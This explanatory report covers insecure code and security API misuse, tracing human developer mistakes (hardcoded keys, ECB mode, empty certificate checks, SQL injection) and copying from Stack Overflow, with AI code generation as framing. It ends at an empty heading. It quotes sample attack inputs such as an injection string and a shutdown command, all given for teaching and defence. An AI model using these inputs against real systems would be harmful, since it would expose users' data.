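# Insecure code from AI assistants and the security mistakes of human developers

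## What counts as insecure code, and what is a security API?

Insecure code is code that an attacker can use in a way its author never intended, such as to read another customer's records or log in without a password. Human developers have always written some of it, often by misusing the libraries meant to protect their programs. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, November 2026) describes AI models as writing a growing share of both test and production code. That code is often insecure too, which raises the questions of whether models repeat the mistakes people make and whether the remedies researchers designed for people, such as warnings and simpler libraries, work on models.

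### Weakness, vulnerability and misuse

The Python function below searches a database for items that belong to the logged-in user. It adapts an example from *CWE-89*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of weakness types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

```python
def find_items(db, user, name):
    sql = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user
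           + "' AND itemname = '" + name + "'")
    return db.execute(sql).fetchall()
```

Code can pass every test and still be open to SQL injection, an attack in which the database reads a user's input as part of a command in SQL, the language of database queries. Suppose a program lets users search for items they own. A tester logs in as "wiley", searches for "lamp" and gets only wiley's lamps. A search for something wiley doesn't own returns an empty list. Both results are correct. But if someone types `lamp' OR 'a'='a` into the search box, the quote mark after "lamp" ends the text value early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. It now looks for rows where the owner is wiley and the item is a lamp, or where "a" equals "a". The last condition is always true, so the database returns everybody's items.

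The remedy is a parameterized query. The program sends the command with placeholders in it and hands over the values separately, so the database never treats a value as part of the command:

```python
    sql = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?"
    return db.execute(sql, (user, name)).fetchall()
```

For ordinary searches the two versions return the same rows. A functional test checks that a program does what it should, and on that score there is nothing to choose between them. (A tester who happened to search for "O'Reilly" would get an error from the first version, and might start to wonder.)

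MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes a weakness from a vulnerability. A weakness is a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that results from a weakness and that an attacker can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Concatenating user input into a query is a weakness of type CWE-89. If a shop's public search page calls the function above, the shop has a vulnerability. If the function only received values from a fixed list inside the program, the weakness would still be there, but an attacker might have no way to exploit it.

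A known vulnerability in a particular product gets a separate identifier, a CVE number, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. One type can include many such vulnerabilities. *CWE-89*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), counts 28,532 recorded vulnerabilities of that type, possibly with some duplicates.

An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions through which a program uses a library. A security API provides a security feature, such as encryption, password hashing or a secure connection. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) stress in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* that such an API gives protection only if the program calls it correctly. API misuse means calling it in a way that runs but removes the protection, such as encrypting data with a key that is the same in every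 copy of the program. The search function above contains a weakness but no API misuse, because it calls no security API.

### The security functions that recur

**Passwords.** A website that checks passwords has no need to keep them. It can keep a hash of each one, the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse, and at login compare that with the hash of what the user typed. Thieves who copy the file of hashes can still guess, hashing one candidate after another until something matches, and the other precautions exist to make guessing expensive. A salt is a value, normally random, that the site creates for each account and hashes together with the password. Two users with the same password then get different hashes, and a thief has to attack each account separately. A slow key-derivation function makes every guess cost more, typically by repeating the hashing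 many times. (The name comes from its other use, turning a password into an encryption key.)

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the American standards agency, require a salt and a suitable password-hashing scheme, and recommend making the hash as demanding to compute as the login service can handle. A constant salt or too few repetitions of the hash defeats these precautions, and Mousavi and colleagues count anything under 1,000 repetitions as misuse. A fast hash such as SHA-256 is good for checking that a file has not changed, but a draft on password storage at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, lists it as unsuitable for passwords.

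**Encryption.** Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data. The key has to be secret and unpredictable. A key typed into the source code is a hardcoded secret, and anyone who can read the code can use it. The standard cipher, AES, works on blocks of 16 bytes, and the mode determines how it handles longer messages. ECB mode encrypts each block on its own, so identical blocks produce identical output and patterns in the data remain visible. CBC mode mixes each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. The first block has no predecessor, so the program supplies an initialization vector instead. That vector should be new and unpredictable for every message, because if it never changes, two messages that start with the same block will also start with the same encrypted block under the same key.

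A programmer can create a working AES cipher in Java without specifying a mode. Two of Java's built-in providers default to ECB mode for many symmetric ciphers, according to Oracle's *JDK Providers Documentation*, which also warns that ECB can completely disclose confidential data.

**Secure connections.** TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, is meant to keep data crossing a network unintelligible to outsiders and unmodified on arrival, according to Oracle's *Java Secure Socket Extension (JSSE) Reference Guide*. This doesn't help if the program has connected to an attacker's machine, so the server presents a certificate, a file that ties a name to a cryptographic key and is signed by a certificate authority. The program must then make two checks. Certificate validation follows the signatures back to an authority that the program trusts. Hostname verification compares the name in the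 certificate with the name of the server the program meant to reach. An attacker can get a genuine certificate for his own domain, and a program that tries to reach a bank but doesn't check the name will accept that certificate as the bank's.

GitHub's *Unsafe certificate trust* notes that Java doesn't verify hostnames on raw TLS sockets unless the program enables the check. Other programs disable the check explicitly. Mousavi and colleagues give an example whose only instruction is to return "true" for every server. An ordinary test doesn't expose the flaw because such code still connects to the right server.

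OAuth lets a user give an application access to their account at another service without sharing their password. The application sends the user's browser to the service, the user agrees, and the service sends the browser back with a short-lived authorization code. The application exchanges the code for an access token, which it uses to access the account.

Two well-known attacks target this exchange. In the first, an attacker tricks a victim's browser into delivering a response the victim never requested, which ties the victim's session to the attacker's account. To prevent this, the application sends a random value, the state parameter, with its request, ties it to the user's browser, and rejects any response without it. In the second, an attacker steals the authorization code on its way back. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects against this by having the application generate a secret,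 send only a hash of it at the start, and reveal the secret when it redeems the code, so a thief who has only the code can't redeem it.

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) requires PKCE for public clients (applications, such as phone apps, that cannot keep a secret) and recommends it for other clients. It also lets an application rely on PKCE instead of the state parameter once the application has confirmed that the service supports PKCE. A missing state parameter is therefore not always a mistake, and a reviewer has to check the rest of the program before calling it one.

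### How a model writes a program

A code model is a language model, a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It learns these probabilities by training on very large amounts of text, including public source code, and its makers usually train it further to follow instructions. To produce a program, software gives the model a prompt, picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the program is complete. This process does not check whether the program is secure. If the prompt asks for encryption without specifying a mode, the program will use whichever mode the training made likely. Public code contains both correct and incorrect calls to security APIs, and *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may learn both.

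Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe program once and an unsafe one the next time. To account for this, Mousavi et al. and Lu et al. each requested 30 programs for every task description. Lunghi et al. had the models always choose the most probable token, but the output of models accessed over the internet still varied, so they ran those experiments three times.

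An assistant is a model that writes or completes code for a developer, who decides what to keep. An agent works more independently, editing files, running commands and tests, and revising its code over many steps. Running tests lets an agent catch errors that an assistant would leave to the developer, but it helps with the search function at the start of this section only if the tests include an attack.

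### How researchers judge code

The most direct way to tell whether a program is insecure is to have an expert read it. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) hand-labelled 1,080 programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 benchmark tasks. One reviewer read all of them, and a second independently read 108. The two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.94 out of 1). They judged 39% of the programs vulnerable. But each task targeted one CWE type, and the reviewers looked only for that type, so a program they labelled secure could still contain other flaws. Reading is also slow, and few research teams can do it for tens of thousands of programs.

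Most studies therefore use a static analyser, a program that looks for faults in code without running it. Firouzi and Ghafari list nine studies of model-written code published at leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used a static analyser, and four of those eight included no manual inspection.

The simpler analysers match patterns. Bandit parses a Python program into a tree and checks the tree against its rules, and Semgrep compares code with patterns that look much like code themselves. Such rules raise alerts even when the task requires what they forbid. Lunghi and colleagues give the example of BaxBench, a set of web-server tasks whose specification requires the server to accept connections from other machines. Semgrep has a rule against this, so it flags programs that follow the specification.

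CodeQL and similar tools trace data through the program, for example from a search box to a database command. MITRE notes that such a tool may raise a false alarm if it doesn't detect that the program has already checked its input, and may miss a database command that passes through a library whose code it can't access.

Two numbers describe these errors. Precision is the share of a tool's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of the real faults that it finds. CryptoGuard, an analyser for Java cryptography, had a precision of 100% on one benchmark and a recall of 49%, according to Mousavi and colleagues: every alert was right, and it missed half the misuse. Firouzi and Ghafari measured the two general-purpose tools against their hand labels:

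| Tool | Programs it passed as secure | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep | 60% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| CodeQL | 80% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Human reviewers | 61% | – | – |

Semgrep's total was one point from the human figure mostly by luck, because its errors nearly cancelled out. Its precision and recall imply that it missed about 190 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 200 secure ones. Firouzi and Ghafari report program-by-program agreement of 65% for Semgrep and 61% for CodeQL, but their precision and recall figures imply something closer to 63% and 68%, so it is uncertain which tool agreed more often. A study that reports only a static analyser's total could get the overall rate about right while misclassifying a third of the programs.

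The errors get worse when the same tool both guides a model and grades it. Lunghi and colleagues used the RiskyPy benchmark to compare models that received analyser alerts with models that did not. Receiving alerts significantly raised the share of working programs that triggered no alerts in all 12 comparisons. When the team judged security with a separate language model, which they had validated against human labels, the gain was significant in only 2.

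A successful attack is the strongest evidence that code is vulnerable. Researchers run the program in an isolated environment, send it hostile input and see whether they get data or access they shouldn't have. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) uses the term "static-pass dynamic-fail" for programs in which the static analysers Bandit and Semgrep find nothing but an attack succeeds. Such programs may be common. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 tasks with functional and security tests, Lunghi and colleagues found that the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

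A failed attack is much weaker evidence about the security of code than a successful one, because the tester may have tried the wrong attack or the attack may never have reached the code. For example, when a model changes code in response to Semgrep's alert on a BaxBench task, it typically restricts the server to connections from the machine the server runs on. The exploits then can't reach the server, so the rate of successful attacks falls even though the code is no safer. Only the functional tests reveal the problem, because they now fail too.

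The better studies of security APIs combine methods. Lu and colleagues ran CryptoGuard on every valid program, had one author review all of them without seeing the tool's findings, and then re-examined each disagreement. Their criteria cover 13 types of misuse, from constant keys to missing certificate checks. A program with none of these counts as having no detected misuse, even if it has other flaws.

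It also matters which programs go into the count. The misuse rate is the share of examined programs that contain at least one API misuse, and studies usually examine only some of what a model produced. Mousavi and colleagues asked for 1,440 programs. They kept 1,057 as valid, discarded another 111 that did not use the intended API, and calculated the misuse rate from the remaining 946. Lu and colleagues make the arithmetic explicit. With N attempts, V valid programs (those that compile and use the required API) and M valid programs with detected misuse, they report three figures:

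- validity, V/N
- misuse among valid programs, M/V
- joint yield, (V − M)/N, the share of all attempts that gave a valid program with no detected misuse

A remedy can improve the second figure but worsen the third. For example, a security instruction might lead a model to attempt elaborate code that often fails to compile. M/V could then fall even though the developer gets fewer usable programs.

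## Why do human developers misuse security APIs?

Researchers were finding API misuse in human-written software long before anyone measured it in model output. Studies of released programs show how often it happens. Surveys and experiments reveal more about why, but they involve fewer people and smaller tasks.

### How common misuse is

In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues examined how programs other than web browsers check a server's certificate before sending it data. They diverted each program's connections to their own machine, which acted as an attacker between the program and the real server and presented three certificates. One had the right server name but was self-signed, meaning it was signed by its owner rather than by a certificate authority. Another was self-signed and also had the wrong name. The third was issued by a trusted authority,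 but for an unrelated domain. A program that performs both certificate validation and hostname verification refuses all three.

Many well-known programs accepted at least one certificate they should have rejected. They included Amazon's and PayPal's libraries for passing on customers' payment details, payment modules in four shopping-cart packages, the instant messenger Trillian and the Android app of the American bank Chase. Anyone running a malicious Wi-Fi access point could have collected the passwords of Chase customers who connected through it. Georgiev and colleagues give no overall failure rate, so their study doesn't show how common the problem was.

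Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, do give a rate. They downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's app store and found 15,134 that used Java's cryptographic functions. Their static analyser, CryptoLint, works backwards from each call to such a function to find where the key, salt or other input came from, and raises an alert if the program always supplies the same value. It finished analysing 11,748 apps. Of these, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one of six rules:

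| Rule | Apps that broke it | Share of 11,748 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't encrypt in ECB mode | 7,656 | 65% |
| Don't use a constant encryption key | 3,644 | 31% |
| Don't use a constant initialization vector in CBC mode | 1,932 | 16% |
| Use at least 1,000 repetitions to turn a password into a key | 1,636 | 14% |
| Don't start the secure random number generator from a constant | 1,629 | 14% |
| Don't use a constant salt to turn a password into a key | 1,574 | 13% |

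The 88% is a misuse rate among apps that use cryptography. The same 10,327 apps make up about 7% of everything the team downloaded.

Later work found similar rates elsewhere. Feichtner, in *A Comparative Study of Misapplied Crypto in Android and iOS*, cites a figure of 82% for iPhone apps. *CryptoExplorer* (2020) cites a study of 2,324 Java projects on GitHub, more than 72% of which contained a misuse. Of the 1,578 developers who had contributed cryptographic code to those projects, 41% had got it wrong every time.

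It is less clear how much harm this misuse does. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) objects that the Android studies, which reported misuse rates between 87% and 96%, never examined in depth whether their findings were valid or severe. An analyser that searches for constants can also mistake a harmless one for a key or a password. *CryptoGuard* (2018) describes this problem as unsolved in earlier tools. Even a real misuse may matter little. For example, Google's library for checking app licences used a constant initialization vector, but only to make the licence data hard to read, not to keep it secret.

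At the other extreme, Egele and colleagues examined a game with at least 50 million installations that encrypted its traffic with a constant key. They extracted the key from the app and read the traffic. Most cases probably lie in between. According to Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities*, the developers of Crylogger, a different analyser, took 28 apps apart by hand and found 14 open to attack, though some of the attacks required the attacker to already have extra privileges on the phone. The sample is small, but it is a good reason not to treat the 88% misuse rate as the share of apps that can be exploited.

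### Libraries that are hard to use correctly

For *Jumping Through Hoops* (2016), Nadi, Krüger and colleagues read the 100 most-viewed questions about Java cryptography on the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow to find out where developers get stuck. Seven were about something else. In 53 of the other 93 (57%), the developer had some idea of which algorithm to use but couldn't work out how to call the library. One developer, for example, ignored the encrypted bytes returned by a function that encrypts part of a message, so the message no longer decrypted correctly. Only 14 questions (15%) were mainly due to a lack of knowledge about cryptography. In one of those, the developer asked how to decrypt a SHA-256 hash, which is impossible by design.

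The team also surveyed 37 developers who used these libraries. 65% of the developers rated the library they used most as hard to use, including nine who described themselves as very knowledgeable about cryptography. None said they frequently had trouble deciding which concept they needed, such as encryption or hashing, but 35% frequently struggled to find the right sequence of calls, and 32% to find the right parameters.

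These questions are only indirect evidence of API misuse. People usually ask for help when their program doesn't work, but code that misuses an API still runs. Somebody whose program encrypts everything in ECB mode, for example, sees no error to ask about. So the questions show that the libraries are difficult, but only the studies of released code show that this difficulty leads to insecure programs.

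Egele and colleagues found 7,656 apps that used ECB mode. In 5,656 of them, the developer had named a cipher but no mode, so Android's default provider used ECB. The other 2,000 had asked for ECB explicitly. Nearly half of all the apps analysed therefore broke a rule because their developers hadn't specified a mode.

A safe default isn't always enough, because developers can override it by mistake. cURL, a popular library for fetching data from servers, had two similar-looking settings for certificates. VERIFYPEER, which controlled certificate validation, was either true or false. VERIFYHOST, which controlled hostname verification, took a number. The default, 2, made cURL compare the name in the certificate with the name of the server, while 1 only made it check that the certificate contained a name. Amazon's programmers set both to "true". For VERIFYHOST, "true" became 1, so their attempt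 to turn on hostname verification replaced the safe default and disabled the check.

PayPal's programmers made the same mistake in April 2012, in an update meant to fix a version that had disabled every check. Georgiev and colleagues call this interface "almost perversely bad". In a mailing-list post also titled *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, cURL's lead developer, Stenberg (2012), attributed the remark to that one setting, which takes three values where developers expected two.

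Other libraries reported failures in ways that programmers overlooked. OpenSSL could complete a connection despite a bad certificate, leaving the program to check afterwards whether the certificate had passed validation. Trillian used OpenSSL but didn't make this check. In GnuTLS, the certificate validation function returned a negative number for some failures but zero for others, including a certificate from an untrusted authority. The text browser Lynx checked for problems only when the number was negative, so it accepted such certificates.

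Programmers sometimes ship a security flaw without calling a security API themselves. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a Java library for web connections, didn't verify hostnames. Other libraries used it for their connections, and applications such as Amazon's tools for managing cloud servers used those libraries. Version 4 added the check, but years later some of those libraries still shipped with version 3.

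### Gaps in understanding

Field studies show the mistakes developers made, but researchers have to guess at the causes. To learn more, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, spent six months studying 94 projects from a programming competition called Build It, Break It, Fix It. Teams had about two weeks to write a tamper-resistant log, a bank and cash machine that communicate securely, or a database with access controls. They scored points for speed and features, then lost points if rival teams broke in. Between them, the rival teams and the researchers found 182 distinct vulnerabilities in the projects.

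Slips, where a team had a sound approach and made a small programming error, turned up in only 21% of projects. Errors that came from misunderstanding security appeared in 78%. This broad group breaks down into three kinds, and a project could have more than one:

- In 45% of projects, the team didn't attempt a protection that the task needed but that wasn't obvious. Several teams encrypted their data and did nothing to stop an attacker altering it.
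- In 44%, the team used a suitable mechanism but got the concept wrong, for example by supplying a fixed value where the library needed a random one.
- In 21%, the team chose the wrong mechanism.

Misunderstandings were more common than slips, and rival teams were also more likely to miss them. The teams exploited 71% of the misunderstandings, compared with 97% of the slips. The researchers rated 35% of the misunderstandings and none of the slips as difficult to exploit.

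Participants had an average of 8.9 years of development experience, and about three-quarters of the teams were finishing a series of online courses that included software security and cryptography. They also knew that rivals would attack their code. The 45% who left a protection out entirely may well understate the rate among developers whose attention is on something else.

Even a careful developer can misuse encryption repeatedly, as happened with a password manager that Egele and colleagues followed through two years of public revisions. The first versions added two random bytes to the front of each password and encrypted it with AES in ECB mode. The developer seems to have known that identical passwords shouldn't look identical when encrypted. But in ECB mode the random bytes disguised only the first block, which held 14 bytes of the password. A later version switched to CBC mode but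 used a constant initialization vector, so only the two random bytes varied, and two copies of a password still had a 1 in 65,536 chance of looking identical when encrypted. The next revision generated the vectors at random, but with Java's ordinary random number generator instead of the one meant for cryptography.

### Whether experience helps

Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *API Blindspots*, tested whether developers notice security risks in code they are reading. They recruited 109 people, 70 of them professionals, and didn't tell them the study was about security. Each person worked through six short Java programs, four of which contained a blindspot, the researchers' term for a function whose security consequences are easy to overlook. One program sets the date on a Windows server by pasting whatever the caller supplies into a system command. If the caller supplies a date followed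 by `&& shutdown /s`, the server changes its date and shuts down. Participants had to choose the true statement from a list, and the right answer was that the function "might do more than change the date".

The odds of a correct answer were 0.44 times as high for programs with a blindspot as for programs without one (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.63). People didn't rate the programs with blindspots as harder and were about as confident in their answers to them. In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, Brun, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 129 Python developers and 22 new APIs and again found that blindspots reduced accuracy.

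The result is weaker evidence about security APIs than it seems, because the gap appeared in programs that read and write files or other data but not in those that use cryptography. People didn't necessarily spot the cryptographic traps, since they also did poorly on the cryptographic programs without a trap, and there were only two of those. The four cryptographic traps also mostly produced damaged output that nobody could decrypt properly, whereas the misuse in Android apps produced output that decrypted correctly but wasn't secure.

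Neither years of programming nor skill in Java predicted who would notice a blindspot. Brun and his co-authors conclude that experience and education alone don't overcome the problem. But the estimate for years of programming in the Java experiment (an odds ratio anywhere from 0.15 to 4.45) was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

A bigger study by Acar, Stransky and colleagues (2017), *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users*, did find a link. It gave 307 active users of GitHub, the code-hosting site, the same security-related programming tasks. The security and correctness of their code differed with their years of experience, but security didn't differ significantly between people with and without a security background. The participants wrote code instead of reading it, which may explain part of the disagreement. Experience probably helps somewhat, but the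 competition teams had plenty of it, and 78% of their projects still contained a misunderstanding.

### A certificate error, step by step

Several causes can combine in a single task. Suppose a developer is writing an Android app that sends orders to her company's server. The test server has a self-signed certificate, so Java rejects the connection with an untrusted-certificate error.

Her first mistake is to misunderstand what a certificate is for. An app uses the certificate to check that it has reached the right server and not an attacker's machine. She reasons that her app can safely accept any certificate because it will only ever connect to one server. Georgiev and colleagues found a developer making the same argument on a forum.

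She searches for the error message, finds an answer that makes it go away and copies the code, which replaces Java's certificate check with her own:

```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {
    // no check
}
```

The design of this Java API makes it easy for a developer to accept invalid certificates by mistake. The function that checks a certificate must raise an error to reject it, and Java treats a normal return as approval, so an empty function approves every certificate.

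The app now connects and the orders arrive. She notices nothing wrong because she has tested it only against the right server. A test with a certificate issued to somebody else would have exposed the flaw in seconds. Georgiev and colleagues thought it obvious that many of the programs they broke had never been tested this way.

Before release, the company moves the app to its real server, which has a proper certificate. The original check would now succeed, but the empty one succeeds too, and she forgets to remove it. Something like this may have happened at Chase. The bank's app called the genuine check after a return statement, so the call never ran. Georgiev and colleagues guess that this was a temporary fix from development that somehow reached customers.

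A colleague who later finds the problem could still get the repair wrong, as PayPal's programmers did when they set both cURL options to "true". The original developer could have avoided the problem by leaving the code alone and adding the test server's certificate authority to a temporary list of trusted authorities, used only during testing. That takes longer than pasting in an empty function, and the app would behave the same that day either way.

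### Students, contests and professional teams

Most of what researchers know about causes comes from people who volunteered for a study or entered a contest. In *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies*, Serafini, Horstmann and Naiakshina (2024) note that in earlier research company developers did better than freelancers and computer science students, and that the company environment significantly influenced how they handled security. But Acar and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and others, or between students and others. These findings could both be true, because a professional who completes a set task for an online study has no colleague to review the code and no security team to set requirements, and such support may be why professionals do better at work.

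Votipka and colleagues argue that the competition resembled real work in some ways: teams were short of time, rewards for features came before penalties for insecurity, and typical projects were about a thousand lines long. But the teams started from scratch and chose their own languages and libraries, while company developers often maintain other people's code. The ratio of slips to misunderstandings could easily be different in a large company with good reviewers.

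The field studies don't have this weakness. Amazon, PayPal and Chase employed professionals, and the misuse still reached their customers. But the code doesn't show why a developer made a mistake. A constant key looks the same whether the developer didn't know better, was in a hurry or forgot to remove a test value. Professional teams probably make all these kinds of mistake, but we can't assume they make them in the proportions found among volunteers.

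### Five types of failure

Finished code rarely reveals what its author was thinking, so the types below are defined as far as possible by what a reviewer can see. This means they also apply to code that no human wrote. They can overlap, because a misunderstanding often leads to a wrong parameter.

- *No attempt.* The program needs a protection and has no code for it, like the competition projects that encrypted data but did nothing to detect tampering.
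- *Misunderstanding.* The program contains a security measure that can't do the job it is there for, such as encryption of stored passwords where the site should hash them, or a certificate check that approves everything.
- *Wrong parameter.* The program calls a suitable function with an unsafe value, or leaves out a value and gets an unsafe default. Examples are a constant key, ECB mode and "true" for cURL's VERIFYHOST.
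- *Forgotten step.* The program makes some of the necessary calls and omits another, as when Trillian never asked whether the certificate had passed.
- *Slip.* The approach is sound and the code has a small programming error. Apache Libcloud, a Python library for cloud services, did compare hostnames, but its search pattern was too loose, and it accepted a certificate for oogle.com as proof that it had reached google.com.

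## How does copying example code spread security mistakes?

The Android developer who disabled her certificate check had copied the code from an online answer. To learn how such code spreads, researchers have studied where developers look for help, how safe the answers are, which answers a search engine lists first, and how much of the code ends up in released apps. Most of these studies are about Stack Overflow.

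### Working code and secure code

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe a survey and an experiment that they presented a year earlier in *You Get Where You're Looking for*. For the survey, they emailed 50,000 Android developers and got 295 complete responses. About half of these developers used HTTPS in their apps, and a quarter encrypted stored data. At least three-quarters of them had looked these topics up, and most had used a search engine or Stack Overflow, as they would for any other programming problem. With a response rate below 1%, the survey may not represent Android developers in general.

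The experiment tested whether the source makes a difference. Fifty-four people, most of them students, had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks in a partly written location-tracking app. One group could use only Android's official documentation, one only Stack Overflow, one only two books, and one any source. The instructions didn't ask for security. Every task had secure and insecure solutions, and the researchers had checked that a secure one was available in every source. In one task, the app had to connect to a server whose certificate carried the wrong name. Participants could write an exception for that one certificate, which was secure, or make the app accept all certificates, which was not.

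| Source | Tasks with a working solution | Working solutions that were secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Books | 66% | 27 of 37 (73%) |
| Official documentation | 40% | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Free choice | – | 19 of 29 (66%) |

The Stack Overflow and documentation groups each produced 18 working solutions that were secure, but the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that were insecure, compared with 3 in the documentation group. People with only the documentation more often ended up with no working code. Some of them could explain or sketch a secure solution but couldn't write it. Stack Overflow helped people finish, but in this experiment the extra finished work was mostly insecure. That is arguably worse than unfinished work, because a missing certificate check is harder to notice than a missing feature.

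Participants who could use any resource ended up behaving much like the Stack Overflow group. For nearly all of them, at least half of the pages they visited were official documentation, but they often pasted in a snippet from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Some participants knew this was risky, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway.

The groups were small, and only the certificate task involved a security API in the sense used here. The other tasks involved choices such as where an app stores a password and which permissions it requests. The experiment is therefore better evidence about security decisions in general than about API misuse.

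### Whether votes identify safe answers

A developer who finds several answers can check how other users rated them. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, tested whether this helps. They began with 25,855 snippets from Stack Overflow that seemed to use Java security libraries. That was too many to read, so they read only the 8,690 that had at least one near-copy elsewhere on the site. Many had nothing to do with security. Of the 1,429 answers that remained, 644 (45%) contained insecure code.

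The share of insecure answers varied widely by topic. It was 70% for secure connections (355 of 505 answers), 29% for hashing and 6% for public-key encryption. The researchers also counted old versions of TLS as insecure, so the 355 answers may not all have disabled certificate checks.

Votes don't seem to be a reliable sign of whether an answer's code is secure. Insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure ones 5, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.97), and a few very popular insecure answers probably pulled up the average. Acceptance by the person who asked the question is not a reliable sign either, since 239 of 536 accepted answers were insecure, the same 45% as in the whole sample. Users with enough reputation for the site's "trusted user" status did somewhat better, but 34% of their answers were still insecure.

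Chen and colleagues suggest that people vote for code that is simple and solves their problem. A function that accepts every certificate does both.

Users also copy code from one answer to another. In the largest group of insecure near-copies, 32 answers disabled certificate checks, and askers had accepted 13 of them. For 25 of the 32, neither the answer nor the comments mentioned the danger. In another case, a highly rated user posted almost the same encryption code for two askers, using ECB mode for one and CFB, a safer mode, for the other. Each asker had requested the mode they got, and the user didn't mention that ECB is weak.

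Answers can also become unsafe over time. Four of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used TLS 1.0, which developers still considered secure at the time. A search can bring up such an answer many years later.

### From Stack Overflow to Google Play

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, extracted every Android snippet on Stack Overflow that called a security API, and classed 1,161 of the 3,834 distinct snippets (30%) as insecure. Reviewers hand-labelled the 1,360 snippets that came from answers, and the team used those labels to train a classifier that judged the rest by the words in the code. In its best test, the classifier was right about 90% of the time.

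The team then looked for the snippets in 1.3 million free apps from Google Play. They converted each snippet into a graph showing how its instructions pass data to one another, and searched the apps for nearly identical graphs. A match also had to contain the same calls to security APIs and the same constants, such as a key or the name of a cipher. A text search wouldn't have worked, because the apps were already compiled and developers change names in the code they paste.

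They found matches in 200,672 apps, or 15.4% of the total, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. Most of them contained the empty certificate check, which turned up in 180,388 apps even though commenters on Stack Overflow had warned against it. An empty function has no calls or constants to compare, so for this snippet the tool looked only for functions with the right names and nothing inside. It would have counted an app whose developer had written the same empty functions without visiting Stack Overflow.

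All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps (3.4%). These matches are better evidence of copying because they required more of the code to be the same. One of these snippets, which encrypts in ECB mode, appeared in about 18,000 apps.

The direction of copying is uncertain too. Far more apps matched code from questions (198,347) than code from answers (40,786), and some matched both. People who ask for help usually post code they already have, so some of the code may have gone from the app to the website. Fischer and colleagues also concede that the app and the post could both have copied it from somewhere else.

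On the other hand, the insecure snippets found in the most apps had more views on Stack Overflow than those found in the fewest, as you would expect if readers were copying them. Among snippets in answers, the first group averaged about 11,900 views and the second about 7,800. Acar and colleagues also mention earlier interviews with Android developers who had made their apps vulnerable by pasting code from the site. So developers do copy unsafe answers into released apps, but the share of apps affected could easily be much lower than 15%.

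### What the search engine lists first

In the experiment with different sources, all participants who were free to choose their source started each attempt with a Google search, so Google's ranking strongly influences which example a developer sees first. In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) asked 192 developers to search for how to set up the cipher, key and initialization vector for AES encryption in Java. The researchers labelled a Stack Overflow page insecure if its top answer contained insecure code.

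The first three search results received 79% of the clicks. There was at least a 22.8% chance that one of those three led to insecure code on Stack Overflow, and a 9.2% chance that one led to secure code there. Many results were pages the team hadn't labelled, such as official documentation. Insecure pages made up 55% of the labelled pages relevant to these tasks but were more than twice as likely as secure ones to appear in the top three, so their greater number doesn't fully explain the gap.

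The team then built a modified search engine that ranked secure pages higher and insecure pages lower. It gave the biggest boost to pages that showed every step. Many safe snippets accept a key as input without showing how to generate one, so a reader has to search for the missing step and may find an unsafe version.

Another 218 developers wrote three short programs, 100 of them using Google's normal ranking and 118 using the modified one. Insecure pages received 84% of the clicks on labelled pages with the normal ranking and about a third with the modified one.

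The modified ranking had much less effect on the code people submitted. Overall, security did not differ significantly between the groups. The benefit appeared only among people who searched more than the median, who submitted an average of 1.9 secure solutions out of three with the modified ranking, compared with 1.6 for those who searched less. With the normal ranking, the average stayed near 1.6 however much people searched.

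This makes sense if the ranking matters, because people who rarely search are barely exposed to it. But the participants chose how much to search, and they worked on their own computers, where they could consult other sources. Fischer and colleagues conclude that ranking directly affects the security of code, but that claim is stronger than these results support. The experiment does make it plausible that a better ranking would help, and the method is attractive because developers wouldn't have to do anything differently.

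Votes can't separate safe code from unsafe code, but they may help a developer choose among answers that someone has already checked. The researchers in this study also tried a simpler ranking that pushed insecure pages to the bottom and ordered the secure ones by votes. On a scale where 1 means a perfect order for security, this ranking scored 0.86, close to the 0.89 of the hand-tuned ranking and far above Google's 0.45.

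### When copying makes code safer

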